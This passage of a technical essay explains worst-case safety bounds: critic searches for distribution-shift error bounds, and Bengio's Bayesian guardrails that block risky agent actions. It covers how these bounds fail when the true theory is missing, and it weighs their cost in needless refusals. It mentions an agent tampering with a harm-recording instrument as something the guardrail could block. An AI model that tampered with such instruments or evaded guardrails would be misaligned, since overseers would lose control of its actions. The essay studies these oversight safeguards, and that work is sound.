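The method also assumes that the classifier's errors in the overlap make up no larger a share of the target data than of the source data. This can fail even if the classifier is equally accurate on both. Suppose it gets 10% of inputs in the overlap wrong, and the overlap contains 20% of source inputs but 50% of target inputs. Errors in the overlap then make up 2% of the source data and 5% of the target data.

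The search trains a critic by minimising a smooth loss, because gradient steps can't maximise a count of disagreements directly. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the losses used in earlier work are Bayes-inconsistent with more than two classes. Minimising them may therefore not maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic.

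The cause is an imbalance between the agreement and disagreement parts of the loss. To maximise the discrepancy, the critic should disagree on every input that is more common in the target data than in the source data. When a critic gives all $K$ classes the same score, the agreement part of Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, in the form that Marchant and colleagues analyse, pulls it towards the classifier's label with strength $(K-1)/K$, and the disagreement part pulls it away with strength $1/2$. With ten classes the strengths are 0.9 and 0.5, so the critic still agrees on inputs that are up to 1.8 times as common in the target data. With two classes the strengths are equal and the problem disappears.

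As a remedy, Marchant and colleagues propose the disagreement loss $-\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability the critic gives to the classifier's label. The combined loss is lowest when $q$ equals the input's source density divided by the sum of its source and target densities. This value of $q$ is below one half exactly when the input is more common in the target data than in the source data.

They state that this loss is consistent for any number of classes, but the result seems to need an extra rule. Suppose there are three classes and an input's source and target densities are in the ratio 2 to 3. The best $q$ is then 0.4. If the critic gives each of the other two classes 0.3, the loss is at its minimum, but the critic's most probable label is still the classifier's. Counting the critic as disagreeing whenever $q$ is below one half would fix this.

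In practice the new loss did better, finding the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. When Marchant and colleagues altered half of the target images to make the bound fail, the new loss found the largest discrepancy every time. With either loss, the bound still failed more often than guaranteed on the unaltered data when $\delta$ was small.

Mishra and Liu's refinement makes the critic disagree less, which gives a tighter bound that fails more often, while Marchant and colleagues' refinement makes it disagree more, which gives a looser and safer bound. A tighter bound is an improvement only if the critic still disagrees at least as much as the truth does, so a bound that is tight because the search was weak can easily be mistaken for a good result.

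### The most cautious member of the committee

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a similar bound for AI agents, systems that choose actions. His *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024) lists confidently wrong predictions of harm among the things humanity cannot risk from a superintelligent AI. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, he describes ordinary safety tests as spot checks that try to judge an AI in general from special cases. The alternative is to estimate the risk of each action just before the agent takes it, and to block the action if the risk is too high.

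Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world that fits the data equally well, and one unknown member has the correct theory. Suppose that nine of ten members put the chance that an action causes harm at 1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is 6.9%, so a rule that permits risks up to 10% would allow the action. But if the tenth member is right, the risk is 60%. Using the highest estimate avoids underestimating the risk, because the correct member's estimate can't exceed it.

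Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues weight them by the posterior. If $h(\tau)$ is the probability of harm that theory $\tau$ predicts for the action, their cautious theory is the one that maximises

$$P(\tau \mid \mathcal{D})\, h(\tau).$$

This score is a theory's posterior multiplied by the probability of harm under that theory. It resembles the product of posterior and divergence in the best sampling distribution for QUAM's estimate, but it is used to find a single theory rather than to sample many. A theory with a posterior of 0.001 and a 60% chance of harm scores 0.0006, which is lower than the 0.00999 for a theory with a posterior of 0.999 and a 1% chance of harm.

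### Independent and dependent data

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the true theory is in the set with a prior above zero, its posterior approaches 1 as data accumulate. (The proof also requires that the theories can be listed one by one and that no two are identical.) After some number of observations, the true theory $\tau^*$ has the highest posterior and keeps it. From then on, the cautious theory $\tilde\tau$ satisfies

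$$P(\tau^* \mid \mathcal{D})\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid \mathcal{D})\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid \mathcal{D})\,h(\tau^*).$$

The left inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true theory, and the right inequality holds because $\tilde\tau$ maximises the product. Dividing by $P(\tau^* \mid \mathcal{D})$ gives $h(\tilde\tau) \ge h(\tau^*)$, so the cautious theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

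Nobody knows how many observations this takes, and until then the bound can fail. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.2 and predicts harm with probability 0.9, while a false theory has a posterior of 0.8 and predicts harm with probability 0.3. The products are 0.18 and 0.24, so the rule selects the false theory and reports a risk of 0.3.

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its earlier actions affect what it observes later. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues use a weaker result. If the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior probability does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, that inverse has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. The posterior of a true theory with a prior of 0.1 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below 0.001.

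The guardrail can therefore keep every theory that might still be true by ranking the theories by posterior and keeping each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in this set forever, so the highest harm estimate in the set never falls below the true risk.

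This also helps when the data can't distinguish two meanings of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when an instrument records harm. Both fit the data equally well as long as the instrument works, so with a small enough $\alpha$ the guardrail probably keeps both. If tampering with the instrument counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt at it, before any data distinguish the two theories.

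### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a small simulated problem. An agent chooses among ten options, each described by ten random binary features, and receives a reward that depends on which features count. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of features that count, all equally likely at first. The highest rewards are also the dangerous ones, because a reward above a threshold makes the machine explode and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 steps.

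They ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and compared the results with two alternatives, one that used the average harm estimate over the posterior and one that used the true theory, which would not be known in practice. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the guardrail for dependent data rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. For values in between, it performed much like the guardrail that used the average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The guardrail based on the bound for independent data was about as restrictive as the one for dependent data with a low $\alpha$.

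The theorem gives a guarantee only when $\alpha$ is small, which makes the guardrail restrictive. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing for any $\alpha$ above 0.001. At large values of $\alpha$, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of an explosion was one half. The experiment confirms that the bound can prevent harm, but gives little evidence that it sacrifices less to do so than the average does.

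Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the total risk. Even the guardrail that used the true theory had many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per step, because 25 steps at that risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

### If the truth is not in the set

The bandit problem satisfies the main premise by design, because the true theory is always one of the 1,024. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen when the true theory is not among the candidates, using a fair coin and two theories, one that predicts 60% heads and one that predicts 40%. Both are equally far from the truth, so the posterior keeps swinging from near-certainty in one to near-certainty in the other. If heads means harm, the true risk is 50%, but the rule for independent data gives 40% whenever the posterior of the 40% theory exceeds 0.6. This keeps happening however many tosses there are.

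An online critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, calls the premise circular. Confirming that the set contains the true theory would require showing that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. The objection is largely right, though the bound also holds if some theory in the guardrail's set predicts at least as much harm from the action as the true theory does. This is Rosenfeld and Garg's assumption in another setting. It is easier to satisfy than having the true theory in the set, but no easier to check, because checking it requires knowing the true risk.

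### LawZero's later guardrail

Bengio has continued this work at LawZero, a non-profit research organisation he founded. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a safety argument for a network trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements about the world. Its guardrail predicts the log odds of harm with and without releasing an answer, and the system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds by at least a set amount.

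This guardrail is less cautious because it averages over theories instead of using the worst one. Comparing the action with withholding makes up for some of the lost caution. In the committee example, suppose all ten members put the risk at 1% if the system does nothing. The action raises the average from 1% to 6.9%, which adds 2.0 to the log odds, so the guardrail would block it at any threshold up to 2.0. If the committee had a hundred members and only one assigned the action a high risk, the log odds would rise by only 0.47.

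The 2026 paper also defines danger differently, counting a network as dangerous if, according to the exact posterior, deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log odds of harm too much. With this definition, the truth doesn't have to be in the set, but the argument doesn't cover hazards that the posterior underestimates.

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous network:

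$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$$

The paper sorts networks into bands of nearly equal training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a million and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in 10,000. Nobody can calculate either number directly. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

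Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by searching the bands for dangerous networks. Finding many in one band would refute the claim, but finding only one would not, because the claim is about the share of networks that are dangerous. A search that found none would not confirm the claim.

### Finding and not finding

Either bound holds only if the set contains the truth or something at least as bad, and the search comes close enough to the worst member. A guarantee needs an upper limit on the worst case, but any critic or theory that a search returns gives only a lower limit. A failed search therefore does not provide that guarantee by itself, because it may have missed a model that disagrees, unless the set is small enough to check completely, like the bandit's 1,024 theories.

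A failed search can still be evidence that no plausible disagreeing model exists, if we know how often the search finds one when it does exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a model exists. If the search would find it 80% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to 17%. If the search would find it only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 44%. Comparisons with HMC on small problems give some idea of the success rate, but the rate may be quite different for a large network. Comparing searches with one another can at least expose a weak one. The critics in Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments were missing larger discrepancies, but this became apparent only when Marchant and colleagues tried another loss on the same kind of problem.

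Success is easier to verify, because one can examine the model that was found without considering how the search worked. Checking a model found by QUAM takes one pass through the training data and one prediction at the test point. To check a critic, one counts its disagreements on new source and target examples. To check a theory about harm, one compares its posterior with that of the leading theory and looks at the risk it predicts. Someone who distrusts the people who ran the search can repeat these checks.

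A verified counterexample may still give the wrong answer. For example, a critic that disagrees with the classifier on 33% of the clinic's scans may be wrong on all of those scans.

### The price in needless refusals

Adding theories or critics to the set can raise the worst case but never lower it, so a set that is more likely to contain the truth also leads to more refusals. Suppose a clinic requires 70% accuracy and the classifier's actual accuracy there is 80%. With a typical gap of 15 percentage points, the bound guarantees only 65%, so the clinic would reject a classifier that meets its standard. For very flexible networks, the worst case is as uninformative as the full range of plausible predictions.

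Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and no one has bounded how much such theories would restrict an agent.

Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on the stakes and on how much one trusts the posterior. In the committee example, suppose that harm is ten times as bad as a harmless action is good. The action then has a positive expected value at the average risk of 6.9% ($0.931 - 0.69 = 0.24$), but a large negative one at the worst estimate of 60%. If harm is a thousand times as bad, the expected value is negative even at the average risk, so the agent refuses under either estimate. For catastrophic harm, using the worst case therefore changes the decision mainly when the alarming theory has very little posterior weight. The worst case may then be a good reason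 to refuse if that weight is unreliable, but a poor one if the theory really is far-fetched.

Refusing to answer can also cause harm, for example when someone asks about a drug dose in an emergency. The 2026 guardrail is based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and the paper says that situations where refusing is itself risky need a separate analysis.

A refusal is less of a problem if it leads to an inexpensive check. The clinic could ask a specialist to label ten randomly chosen scans on which the critic and the classifier disagree. If the critic is right about at least half of all such scans, the classifier has less than a one in a thousand chance of being right about all ten. An agent can't test an alarming theory this way, because the test would be the dangerous action itself. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could instead demonstrate harmless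 actions, which would give the agent evidence against needlessly alarming theories without the risk.
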